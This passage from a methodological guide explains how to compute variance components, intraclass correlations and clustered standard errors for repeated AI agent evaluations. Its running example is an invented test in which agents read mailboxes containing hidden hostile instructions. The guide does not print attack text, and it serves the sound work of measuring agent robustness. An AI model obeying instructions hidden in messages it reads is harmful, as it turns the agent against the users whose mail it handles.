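| Level 1, GPT-4o | 0.561 | 0.638 | 0.648 |
| Level 1, GPT-5 | 0.774 | 0.796 | 0.797 |
| Level 2, GPT-4o | 0.662 | 0.710 | 0.706 |
| Level 2, GPT-5 | 0.745 | 0.773 | 0.774 |
| Level 3, GPT-4o | 0.304 | 0.480 | 0.428 |
| Level 3, GPT-5 | 0.629 | 0.686 | 0.686 |

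Five of the six predictions are within 0.01 of the reported value. The exception is GPT-4o on the hardest level, where there were only 26 questions and few correct answers. In that case, the missing subtraction would produce a larger fall than the paper reports.

The researchers call the fall "regression to the mean" and conclude that the ICC stabilizes after 8 to 16 runs per question on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest. Most of that apparent stabilization comes from a bias that one subtraction would remove. The estimate is still somewhat noisy with few runs. Zhou and colleagues, who make this subtraction, used two or three runs on half of their puzzles to predict the ICC on the other half. Their predictions were off by about 0.10 on average, compared with 0.08 when they used all five runs.

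### What a high ICC does and does not mean

An agent can have a low ICC even if it is consistent on most tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* calls an ICC of 0.75 or more "good reliability" and one below 0.50 "poor reliability", adapting a scale from medical and psychological measurement. The invented agent's ICC of 0.48 is poor by that scale, although 31 of its 40 tasks came out the same way in all ten runs.

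The ICC depends on the range of tasks as well as on the agent. If we keep only the nine invented tasks with mixed results, the ICC is 0.08. Adding back the 31 tasks that the agent always passes or always fails raises it to 0.48, even though the agent's behaviour on the nine does not change. A benchmark developer could raise the ICC further by adding trivially easy or impossible tasks.

The GAIA results show how this can mislead. On the hardest level, GPT-5's ICC was about twice GPT-4o's, which the paper calls a dramatic improvement in consistency. Within-task variance measures inconsistency directly, and it can be calculated from the reported ICCs and between-task variances.

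| GAIA level | Model | Correct | Between-task variance | Within-task variance | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.100 | 0.078 | 0.561 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.185 | 0.054 | 0.774 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.119 | 0.061 | 0.662 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.187 | 0.064 | 0.745 |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.304 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.629 |

GPT-5's answers varied less from run to run than GPT-4o's on level 1, about the same on level 2, and about twice as much on level 3. Its ICC was still higher than GPT-4o's on level 3 because its between-task variance was eight times as large. GPT-4o got almost everything wrong on that level, so neither kind of variance could be large. GPT-5 could answer some of the questions reliably, others occasionally, and the rest almost never.

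For pass-or-fail outcomes, the within-task variance is approximately μ(1 − μ) × (1 − ICC). If two agents have the same success rate on the same tasks, the one with the higher ICC is more consistent, so the paper's suggestion to use the ICC as a tiebreaker between agents of similar accuracy is sound. When success rates differ, the within-task variance is a better measure of consistency, and the paper recommends reporting it alongside the ICC.

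A low ICC is ambiguous too. On several *EVA-Bench* measures, such as how clearly the agent speaks, the ICC was close to zero because nearly every scenario got a near-perfect score. Scores hardly differed between scenarios, so the low ICC is only weak evidence that the agent was erratic.

Some papers also use "ICC" for a different comparison. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), the ICC is the share of variance that lies between different configurations of an agent on one task, so a high value means that a single run distinguishes configurations well. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that reliability is always a property of a particular claim and design, not of a benchmark alone. An ICC from one of these studies can be used in the formula for the variance of the mean only if its "between" component is the variance between tasks.

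### Why lowering the temperature doesn't help

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variance that comes from the model's random choice of words, and gives an example with true-or-false questions. Suppose the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The between-question variance is then 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The within-question variance falls to zero, but the between-question variance rises to 1/4.

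The total is the same, but repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it. At the original temperature, enough runs per question would have brought the variance for one question close to 1/12. Wang found a similar shift in real data from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. When pairs of models were compared at temperature 0.2, most of the noise came from the choice of questions. At 0.8, most of it came from variation in the models' answers, though the total was about the same.

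Even at temperature zero, an agent's scores vary substantially between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature zero, compared with 0.7 to 1.5 at the models' usual settings. They note that the variation never decreased and sometimes grew. The growth may be chance, because a standard deviation estimated from only ten scores is imprecise. If the true value were 1.4 points throughout, estimates anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.0 would be unsurprising.

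Setting the temperature to zero only delays when two runs diverge. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, two runs of the same task typically first differed at the fifth token at the usual temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero, which is still very early in a complete run.

Changing the temperature can also change the average score that evaluators are trying to measure. With the same software, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. That 11-point drop is many times larger than the noise between runs that the lower temperature was supposed to remove.

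## Environment seeds and conditions shared by many runs

The within-task variance, W, combines the agent's inconsistency with changes in its environment. Separating the two requires a third variance component. How evaluators assign seeds also matters, because a setting shared by all tasks can shift the whole score, and testing more tasks doesn't average out that shift.

### Nested and crossed seeds

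Seeds are nested when each task has its own settings. They are crossed when every task runs under the same set of settings, for example when forty tasks all take place in the same five mailboxes. Using seed number 3 on every task makes the seeds crossed only if that number produces something the tasks share.

Suppose there are n tasks, s seeds per task and k runs per seed. The environment variance, E, is the variance of the failure probability from seed to seed within a task, averaged over tasks. The run variance, R, is the variance between runs with the same task and seed. Together they make up W. With nested seeds:

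variance of the mean = B/n + E/(ns) + R/(nsk)

With crossed seeds, E has two parts. One part, C, is common to all tasks, because some settings are harder on average. The other, I, is an interaction, because a setting can be hard for one task and easy for another:

variance of the mean = B/n + C/s + I/(ns) + R/(nsk)

Adding tasks shrinks every term except C/s.

To split the invented data, suppose each task has its own five seeds. The evaluators used them in order for runs 1 to 5 and again for runs 6 to 10, so each seed has two runs.

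| Task | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 38 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 39 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

On task 37, the agent always fails under two of the seeds and never under the others, so the variation seems to come from the environment. On task 39, the outcomes differ within four of the five pairs, which suggests that the variation comes from the agent.

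1. Over all forty tasks, 14 of the 200 pairs disagree. A pair that disagrees has a variance of 0.5 and a pair that agrees has none, so R is 14 × 0.5/200 = 0.0350.
2. The variance of a task's five seed averages is 0.0219 on average. Subtracting R/2 for luck leaves E = 0.0044.
3. The variance of the forty task failure rates is 0.0396. Subtracting E/5 and R/10 leaves B = 0.0352.

The environment therefore accounts for about a tenth of the within-task variance, although this estimate would be negative without task 37. The standard error for new tasks is still 3.1 points. For a rerun of the same forty tasks, it is 0.9 points with the same seeds and 1.0 with new ones.

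### How a shared seed limits precision

Now suppose that the tasks share their seeds, and that the seed decides where the hostile message sits. In half of all seeds it is at the top of the inbox, and the agent's failure rate over all tasks is 12%. In the other half it is further down, and the failure rate is 4%. Both rates are 4 points from the overall 8%, so C = 0.04² = 0.0016. That is only 4% of the within-task variance. If the other components stay as they were (which leaves I = 0.0028), ten runs per task give these standard errors for new tasks and new seeds, in percentage points:

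| Seeds | 40 tasks | 400 tasks | 4,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five for each task, two runs each | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Five shared by all tasks, two runs each | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| One shared by all tasks, ten runs | 5.1 | 4.1 | 4.0 |

With one shared seed and thousands of tasks, the evaluators would report a failure rate close to 4% or close to 12%, depending on the seed they happened to pick. Clustering by task would not warn them. A standard error calculated from the task failure rates would be 3.2, 1.0 or 0.3 points for the three sizes, because C moves all the tasks together and leaves no trace in the differences between them. (When two agents share the seeds, C largely cancels from the difference between their scores.)

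The same limit appears in *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), which studies small agents that search a grid for a ball. The map is the environment seed, and separately trained copies of an agent take the place of tasks. Each of the two agents had 30 copies, all tested on the same 64 maps. For the simpler agent, the variance was 0.0911 between maps and 0.0032 between copies. With 64 maps, the variance between maps alone makes the 95% interval for new maps extend at least 7.4 points on each side, however many copies the researcher trains. Reducing that minimum to 5 points would take about 140 maps.

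Hardy and colleagues prove a similar result for rankings of language models, where the shared condition is the software that turns a model into an agent. The nine leaderboards they analysed each used only two or three such programs. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most about 0.10.

### When every run starts from the same state

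Many benchmarks start every run of a task from one fixed state. The results then show no environment variance, even if the starting state strongly affects scores, because runs from a single state contain no information about what would happen in another.

If each task has its own fixed state, E becomes part of the observed variance between tasks. The standard error for new tasks still covers E, as long as new tasks come with new states, but evaluators can't tell a hard task from an unlucky starting state. If all tasks share one state, C doesn't appear in the data at all.

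*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) groups benchmark tasks into scenarios. Each scenario, such as a simulated shop, has one set of tools and one initial state. Repeated runs of many tasks in that shop would show how much the tasks differ, but not how the agent would do with another shop's database. The paper's formulas treat the environment's set-up as fixed, so the error bars apply to that set-up.

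### DigiWorld

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, built a benchmark that varies the environment deliberately. DigiWorld has 15 Android apps, which the researchers wrote themselves, for activities such as banking, shopping and travel. Its 387 scenarios are task templates, such as sending a sum of money to a contact. Four things vary independently:

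- the details of the task, such as the amount and the recipient
- the data in the app, such as three contacts or fifty
- the visual theme
- the starting screen

Each app has about ten sets of data, ten themes and ten starting states. Combining these with the task details gives more than 3.2 million configurations. Automated checks remove configurations that refer to missing records and those in which the task is impossible (for example, an account has too little money for the transfer) or already done.

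To show what can go wrong without such variation, the researchers recorded the clicks and keystrokes from a frontier model's successful runs, then replayed them with a script of about one megabyte that took no input from the screen.

| Benchmark | Starting state | Frontier model | Replay script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop computers) | Fixed | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (phones, 96 tasks) | Fixed | 32.7% | 41.5% |
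| DigiWorld | Varied | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The script can beat the model it copies because it replays only the model's successful attempts. If the model solves a task 30% of the time, it has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, and a recorded success should work again whenever the task starts from the same state. On DigiWorld, the script succeeded only at simple navigation, such as opening the contacts list, where the button is always in the same place.

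A replay script would also score nearly the same on every run of a static benchmark, so its rerun error bar would be tiny. D'Oro and colleagues defend the cost of their design by arguing that such precision about one configuration is not what matters.

They also measured each source of variation by comparing configurations that differed only in that source. For Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate changed by an average of 18.6 points when the task details changed, 17.1 with different data, 16.1 with a different theme and 14.4 with a different starting screen. These averages differed more between apps than between sources, ranging from 24 to 35 points in the video app and from 5 to 11 in one of the shopping apps.

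These figures overstate the effect of the environment because they compare observed success rates, which also differ by chance. If an agent succeeds half the time in two configurations, and each gets 20 runs, the observed rates will differ by about 13 points on average. The gap is smaller where the agent nearly always passes or fails. The study ran each model 7,740 times, but only 20 times per scenario, so chance probably explains a good part of the four averages, and their order is uncertain. Comparing repeated runs of identical configurations would give a baseline to subtract. The replay test is firmer evidence, but it shows only that memorised actions fail when the environment changes. An agent that looks at the screen may be affected much less.

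### Conditions shared by a whole session

Evaluators often run an entire benchmark in one session, on one cluster of machines and one version of the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* lists slow responses, rate limits, retries and timeouts among the sources of within-task variance, which is right if they affect runs independently. But an hour-long service outage affects every run in progress, so it acts like a shared seed.

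Machine resources can also shift a whole score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, agent software and tasks. The strictest setting stopped any run that exceeded the recommended memory, even briefly. The most generous setting had no limit, and its success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

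| Resources allowed | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | Almost 4 points above three times |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, they let the agent use memory-intensive approaches, which made the benchmark easier. In a second experiment, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points on 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the set-ups are known to match.

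Calling all of this "noise" is a little misleading, because repeating the strict setting a hundred times would give a very precise estimate of the lower score.

Deciding which crashes to retry can also be difficult. Aggarwal and colleagues retry infrastructure failures and score agent failures, which is sensible when the two are distinct. But on one Terminal-Bench task, some models start by installing large data-science packages, which exhausts a tight memory limit, while others write the mathematics themselves with the standard library. Retrying the runs that ran out of memory would discard failures caused by the agent's own choice.

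Scores may also depend on the time of day. Anthropic's engineers noticed such fluctuations but did not measure them. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, measured a similar effect for a single physics problem. They sent the problem to one fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months in 2025, and scored the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. There was no long-term drift, but daily and weekly cycles accounted for 20.3% of the variance of the ten-answer averages, with a swing of 0.139 from peak to trough.

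Those cycles make up only about 2% of the variance of single answers, and their typical size is about 0.04. If they affected every task equally, the standard error of an evaluation done in one sitting could not fall below about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Spreading the runs over five unrelated times would reduce that to 1.7 points. These results come from one problem and an older model without tools, so the size of the effect for current agents is unknown.

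Running an unchanged agent again in a later session directly tests for variation between sessions. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent on the same customer-service tasks three days apart. The success rate changed by 0.00 points, with a 95% interval from −6.98 to +7.27. The result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a shift of several points, and two sessions provide only one difference from which to estimate the variance between sessions. Yu and colleagues treat differences of a few points on this benchmark as ordinary variation and don't compare absolute scores between separate analyses.

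### Which conditions to average over

A condition is a random effect if it will vary in use, no particular value is of special interest, and evaluators can sample several values. Examples are the names in a mailbox, the position of the hostile message, and the load on a server. The error bar should include the variance from random effects, and evaluators should sample as many values of each as is practical.

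A time limit is different, because someone chooses it and the choice changes what the test measures. Memory, model version and agent software are also fixed settings of this kind. Evaluators should state the value of each setting and, if they are interested in several values, give a separate result for each.

Averaging results over a fixed setting, such as a time limit, can hide opposite effects. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes for scientific tasks. With more time, agents built on the small and medium models finished more often, but their finished runs scored lower on average. With the large model, both the completion rate and the average score of finished runs rose.

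Evaluators can sometimes choose a setting, such as a time limit, so that it hardly affects the results. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, which leading models rarely use up, although Sonnet 5 sometimes did.

Evaluators don't have to sample a condition that has only a few possible values. If an app has only a light and a dark theme, they can test both and weight the results by how many people use each, so the theme adds no sampling variance. They do have to sample mailboxes, because there are thousands of possible ones.

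### Recording and scheduling the runs

To separate the components later, evaluators need one row of data per run, with enough detail to show which runs shared what.

| Record for each run | Reason |
|---|---|
| Task and benchmark version | Tasks and graders change |
| Environment seed, and whether other tasks share it | Distinguishes E from C |
| Run number within that seed | Identifies the repeats that measure R |
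| Session, with date and start time | Reveals outages and daily cycles |
| Exact model and agent software versions | Fixed settings |
| Guaranteed memory, memory limit and time limit | Fixed settings |
| How the run ended, and any retries | Separates crashes from ordinary failures |
| Outcome | The score itself |

Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show what a change requires. A new first number means the agents need to be rerun, a new second number means the old runs need to be regraded, and a new third number means the old results are still valid. The run date is useful even when the version is unchanged because, as *Benchmarks as Software* notes, environments change when the outside software they depend on changes.

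For ten runs per task, a workable schedule is five seeds with two runs each, spread over five days. On Monday the evaluators run every task once with its first seed and once with its second, on Tuesday with the second and third, and so on until Friday, when they use the fifth and first. Each seed then appears on two days, so the evaluators can distinguish the effect of a bad day from that of a hard seed. Running the tasks in random order each day keeps outages from always affecting the same tasks. In the invented evaluation, each day would have 80 runs. Without any session effect, the daily failure rates should have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and a much larger spread would suggest that the day affects the results.

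Other ways to divide ten runs per task leave some components mixed together.

| Design | Separate estimates | Mixed or missing |
|---|---|---|
| One seed shared by all tasks, ten runs | R | B mixed with I; C missing |
| One seed for each task, ten runs | R | B mixed with E |
| Ten seeds for each task, one run each | B | E mixed with R |
| Ten seeds shared by all tasks, one run each | B, C | I mixed with R |
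| Five seeds for each task, two runs each | B, E, R | None |
| Five seeds shared by all tasks, two runs each | B, C, I, R | None |

We can separate the variance due to seeds from run-to-run noise only if some seeds have at least two runs on the same task. Hardy and colleagues faced this problem with the leaderboards, which rarely repeat the same combination of task, model and agent software. They therefore could not separate the three-way interaction between these factors from run-to-run noise.

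Reveron-Fonseca used a common yes-or-no rule to decide whether each trained copy of an agent had learned the task. Replaying the saved copies with new random choices changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 copies of the stronger agent, and 76% of the variance in the verdicts was evaluation noise. With only one evaluation per copy, all of that variance would have looked like differences between copies.

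Repeating seeds barely reduces precision here. In the invented evaluation, the standard error for new tasks is 3.1 points whether each task has one run on each of ten seeds or two runs on each of five.

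## Calculating a clustered standard error

The 3.1 points for new tasks came from splitting the variance into B and W. Most software calculates a clustered standard error without this split, using the individual scores and a label that assigns each run to a cluster. The calculation can therefore also handle tasks with unequal numbers of runs and tasks that come in families. Clustered standard errors are routine in economics. *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* (MacKinnon, 2026) reports that roughly half of the papers in the *American Economic Review* between 2021 and 2025 mentioned the term.

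### Adding up the products of residuals

A residual is a run's score minus the overall mean. In the invented data, a failed run has a residual of 0.92 and a successful run has one of −0.08.

The error in the mean of N runs is the sum of the runs' deviations from the true mean, divided by N. Squaring that sum gives the square of each deviation, plus twice the product of the deviations for each pair of runs. The variance of the mean is therefore the expected total of these terms, divided by N².

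If clusters are independent, the products for runs from different clusters average zero, so we leave them out. (We couldn't estimate them all from the residuals anyway. Residuals add up to zero over the whole data set, so the total of all their products is always zero.) The products within each cluster stay in, whatever the correlation there, and they add up to the square of the cluster's summed residuals:

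variance of the mean = (1/N²) × the total, over clusters, of (sum of the cluster's residuals)²

Miller derives this formula by treating the mean as a regression with only a constant, and writes it as the pooled variance plus the products between different answers in the same cluster. If those products sum to zero, the clustered and pooled standard errors are the same.

In task 39, which has six failures and four successes, the residuals add up to 5.2, and the square of that sum is 27.0. The pooled formula includes only the squares of the ten individual residuals, which add up to 5.1. The other 21.9 comes from the products of residuals from different runs.

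| Failures in ten runs | Tasks | Sum of residuals in each | Squared | Total for these tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −0.8 | 0.64 | 19.2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.2 | 10.24 | 20.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 5.2 | 27.04 | 27.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 9.2 | 84.64 | 84.6 |

The last column adds up to 154.4. Dividing by 400² and taking the square root gives a clustered standard error of 0.031, or 3.1 points. The squared deviations of the individual runs add up to only 29.4, which gives the pooled standard error of 1.36 points.

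### With equal runs, average each task first

If each of n tasks has T runs, the sum of the residuals in a task is T times the gap between its failure rate and the overall rate. T cancels, so the clustered variance is the sum of the squared gaps divided by n². The usual variance of the mean of n task rates is the same sum divided by n(n − 1), so it is larger by a factor of n/(n − 1).

Evaluators who run every task the same number of times can therefore average each task's runs and treat the n averages as their data. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on analyzing biological data, calculates its intervals this way from three runs per task.

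The factor n/(n − 1) corrects for measuring the gaps from the estimated mean, which always lies a little closer to the data than the true mean does. The most common version of the clustered formula includes this factor, according to *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022). It raises the standard error from 3.11 to 3.15 points with forty tasks, and by about 5% with ten clusters.

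In pseudocode, with N runs in C clusters:

```
mean = sum of all scores / N
for each cluster c:
    total[c] = sum of (score - mean) over the runs in c
variance = C / (C - 1) * sum of total[c]^2 / N^2
standard_error = square root of variance
```

Clustering by family instead of by task only requires a different label for each run.

### What Inspect calculates

Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses "sample" for a task and "epoch" for each repeat. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, Inspect by default averages a sample's epochs before it calculates any metric, so its `stderr()` function would return the task-clustered standard error of 3.1 points for the invented data. If users switch the averaging off, `stderr()` receives all 400 scores and returns the pooled standard error of 1.36 points.

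To cluster at a higher level, users add a field such as "family" to each sample and call `stderr(cluster="family")`. The documentation doesn't state whether this calculation includes the factor C/(C − 1), but users can check with a small example whose answer they know. The documentation's example clusters GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by "category". It shows the syntax, but clustering by subject would be a mistake if the evaluators chose physics and chemistry on purpose and don't mean them to represent other subjects.

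### The design effect and the effective sample size

The design effect is the true variance of the estimate divided by the variance it would have if all runs were independent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. The width of a confidence interval that allows for clustering is the width of the pooled interval multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

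For the invented data, the clustered variance is 0.00099 and the pooled variance is 0.000184. Their ratio, the design effect, is 5.4. Dividing 400 runs by 5.4 gives an effective sample size of about 74, so the evaluators would have learned about as much from 74 runs, each on a different task.

With equal runs per task, the design effect follows from the intraclass correlation:

1. The variance of the mean is B/n + W/(nT).
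2. If every run were independent, it would be (B + W)/(nT).
3. Dividing the first by the second gives (TB + W)/(B + W).
4. TB + W is the same as (B + W) + (T − 1)B, so the ratio is 1 + (T − 1) × ICC.

An ICC of 0.48 and ten runs give 1 + 9 × 0.48 = 5.3. This is slightly below 5.4 because B and W, estimated separately, sum to 0.0746, while the pooled formula uses 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736.

As T grows, the effective sample size approaches n/ICC, which is only 84 here.

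A small ICC can change a conclusion. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in an agent's stored notes, used 360 runs on 36 facts, ten per fact. The ICC was only 0.077, which gave a design effect of 1.69. The interval for a difference between two groups of runs barely excluded zero before the correction for clustering, and ran from −0.03 to 0.23 after it. The paper treats this correction as a rule of thumb and relies more on a bootstrap that resamples whole facts.

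The correction can also be large when clusters are large. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four language models each answered 120 prompts five times, giving 2,400 answers. The ICC within prompts was 0.258, the design effect 5.9 and the effective sample size 407. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that safety prompts often come from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. At 25 prompts per template, a correlation of only 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.4.

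The formula 1 + (T − 1) × ICC holds for an average over equally sized, independent clusters when the claim is about new clusters. It can mislead in other situations:

- For a rerun of the same forty tasks, the design effect is about 0.53, so the 400 runs are worth about 757 independent ones.
- When two agents attempt the same tasks, shared difficulty makes their difference more precise. *Who Gets Named* notes that a design effect calculated for separate clusters would correct such a comparison in the wrong direction.
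- When cluster sizes are very unequal, the average size can give a poor approximation, especially if the large clusters have unusual failure rates.

The general clustered formula depends on clusters being independent of each other, an assumption that fails if tasks in different clusters share an origin. Clusters can differ in size and in how strongly their tasks are correlated.

### When tasks come in families

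Suppose the evaluators wrote the forty invented tasks from ten templates, four tasks from each. One template might be "summarise the week's messages", with four different hidden instructions. The failures fall into the families like this:

| Family | Failures in its four tasks | Sum of residuals | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 6, 4, 0 | 16.8 | 282.2 |
| B | 4, 2, 2, 1 | 5.8 | 33.6 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 0 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
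| D to J, each | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −3.2 | 10.2 |

The squares add up to 387.6, counting the last row seven times. Multiplying by 10/9, dividing by 400² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 5.2 points. The failure rate is still 8%, but the design effect is now 14.6 and the effective sample size is 27.

Each run is in the same family as nine other runs of the same task and 30 runs of other tasks. A design effect of 14.6 implies a correlation of about 0.3 between runs of different tasks in the same family. Clustering by task treats that correlation as zero.

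The same table supports four standard errors, depending on what the evaluators sampled and what they claim.

| The claim concerns | Standard error |
|---|---|
| A rerun of the same forty tasks | 1.0 point |
| New tasks from the same ten templates | 2.2 points |
| New tasks, if the evaluators drew all forty independently | 3.1 points |
| New templates | 5.2 points |

To calculate the 2.2 points, we compare each task's score with its family's average instead of the overall average. This leaves out the differences between templates.

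The usual 95% interval for new templates would run from −2.2% to 18.2%. A failure rate can't be negative, so this kind of interval seems unsuitable here. With so few clusters, it needs further correction.

### Which level to choose

For a claim about a wider population, evaluators should cluster at the highest level they sampled. Anthropic calls this clustering "on the unit of randomization". If the evaluators picked ten templates from many possible ones and wrote four tasks from each, they should cluster by template. If they wrote forty unrelated tasks and later sorted them into ten topics for a chart, they should cluster by task. If the apps are fixed and the claim concerns only those apps, they should cluster by task or by template within each app.

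Clustering at too low a level is the more familiar mistake. MacKinnon and colleagues report that it generally produces far too many false positives, and that the problem gets worse as observations are added without new clusters. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes this mistake in its own study of how long code survives, which first treated every line as independent. Clustering by commit (a batch of changes saved together) made the intervals 3 to 10 times as wide. Clustering by repository made them 2.4 to 19 times as wide as the original ones, and only six of the fifteen effects remained significant.

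Abadie and colleagues argue against a well-known survey's advice to use "bigger and more aggregate clusters when possible", stopping only when there would be too few clusters. They say this can do harm even in large samples, because the error bar may then allow for unseen groups that play no part in the claim.

Broad clustering also makes the standard error less reliable, even when it is right on average. Suppose the invented families were just the forty tasks split at random into ten groups of four. The average variance over all possible splits would be the same as when clustering by task, but a single split could give a standard error anywhere from 2.3 to 6.0 points, depending on which tasks were grouped together. MacKinnon explains that broad clustering is less reliable because it uses noisy estimates of many covariances that are really zero.

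*A Modified Randomization Test for the Level of Clustering* (2021) simulates data with 48 independent clusters, which an analyst could also combine into four. With 48 clusters, standard tests controlled their error rates and had good power. With four, one test no longer controlled its error rate, another had much less power, and a third never detected an effect.

In the invented data, the families seem to matter. Assigning tasks to families at random would produce a standard error of at least 5.2 points less than 1% of the time. More formal tests compare the variance under two levels of clustering, but MacKinnon recommends them as diagnostics, not as a way to choose the level. A test based on ten families can easily miss a real correlation. If the evaluators sampled templates, they should cluster by template whatever the test shows. They should also report the number of clusters beside the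 number of tasks, as Miller suggests. Including the task-level figure lets readers see how much the standard error depends on the families.

When two groupings cross, as when forty tasks share a set of mailboxes, clustering by task alone is not enough. Two-way clustering adds the variance clustered by task to the variance clustered by mailbox, then subtracts the variance clustered by each combination of the two, which would otherwise count twice. This method requires a reasonable number of clusters in both groupings, so five shared mailboxes would be too few. The subtraction can also leave an implausibly small or even negative variance. As a safeguard, MacKinnon describes also calculating the two one-way standard errors and using the largest of the three.

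### Unequal runs and weights

The mean over runs and the mean over tasks are the same only when every task has the same number of runs. Suppose the evaluators ran task 40 40 more times to find out why the agent kept failing, and it failed every time. The agent has now failed in 72 of 440 runs, or 16.4%, but the average of the forty task rates is still 8%.

The mean over tasks estimates the failure rate on a task drawn at random from the population. The mean over runs estimates something different, since it gives task 40 five times the weight of any other task only because the evaluators were curious about it. The clustered standard error is 9.9 points for the mean over runs and 3.1 points for the mean over tasks. The design effect for the mean over runs is 32, while the formula with an average of eleven runs per task would give 5.8.

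The mean over tasks is usually the better choice for agent evaluations, because the number of runs rarely reflects how common a task is. Lost runs can distort the mean over runs just as extra runs can, for example if long tasks crash more often. Orlanski and colleagues give each of their library-design tasks equal weight, so that a task with more downstream programming problems doesn't count for more.

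Sometimes unequal weights are appropriate. For the company where jobs like task 40 make up 7.5% of the work, the weighted failure rate is 12.7%. To calculate its standard error, we multiply each task's gap from the weighted mean by the task's weight, square the results, add them up, multiply by n/(n − 1) and take the square root. This gives 7.0 percentage points. The weighted estimate fits the company's work better but is much less precise, because it depends heavily on one task.

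The choice of what to average over arises again with families. In the invented data, all the families are the same size, so averaging over families and averaging over tasks both give 8%. If one repository supplied half the tasks in a coding benchmark, it would have half the weight in an average over tasks, but the same weight as a repository with a single task in an average over repositories.

### Evidence from question benchmarks

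In 2024, Miller published early measurements of the effect of clustering, using Anthropic models on question-answering benchmarks rather than agent tasks. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM contains each mathematics question in several languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered standard error divided by naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
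| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |

Squaring the ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 1.2 and 3.5. With the average cluster sizes, these imply ICCs of roughly 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, although the figures for DROP and RACE-H are approximate because passages can have different numbers of questions. RACE-H needs little correction because it has only about three questions per passage and their outcomes are weakly related. Evaluators therefore can't predict how much clustering will matter from cluster size alone.

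### How agent benchmarks handle families

According to *FlyAOC* (2026), many early agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld, were published without formal confidence intervals, partly because of the cost of running agents. *FlyAOC* tests agents that collect published knowledge about fruit-fly genes. A gene can have many annotations, so it calculates its confidence intervals by resampling whole genes.

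More recent agent evaluations that cluster above the task usually do so by code repository. *BountyBench* (2025), a test of attacking and defending real software, resamples both the repositories and the individual security flaws in them, so its intervals account for variation in which repositories are selected. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of coding agents' plans and reports, found ICCs of 0.08 to 0.16 between sessions in the same repository and clustered its standard errors by repository.

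Other papers use clustering only as a secondary check. *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization* (2026) compares ways for an agent to find the code that a bug report is about. It calculates its main intervals as if its roughly 500 tasks were independent, then calculates a second set by resampling the 12 repositories the tasks come from. The check is more reliable on another of the study's data sets, which has 153 repositories. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on bugs in distributed systems, also treats bugs as independent, but it reports the results with each system left out in turn. This can reveal whether the result depends on one system, but it doesn't widen the published interval.

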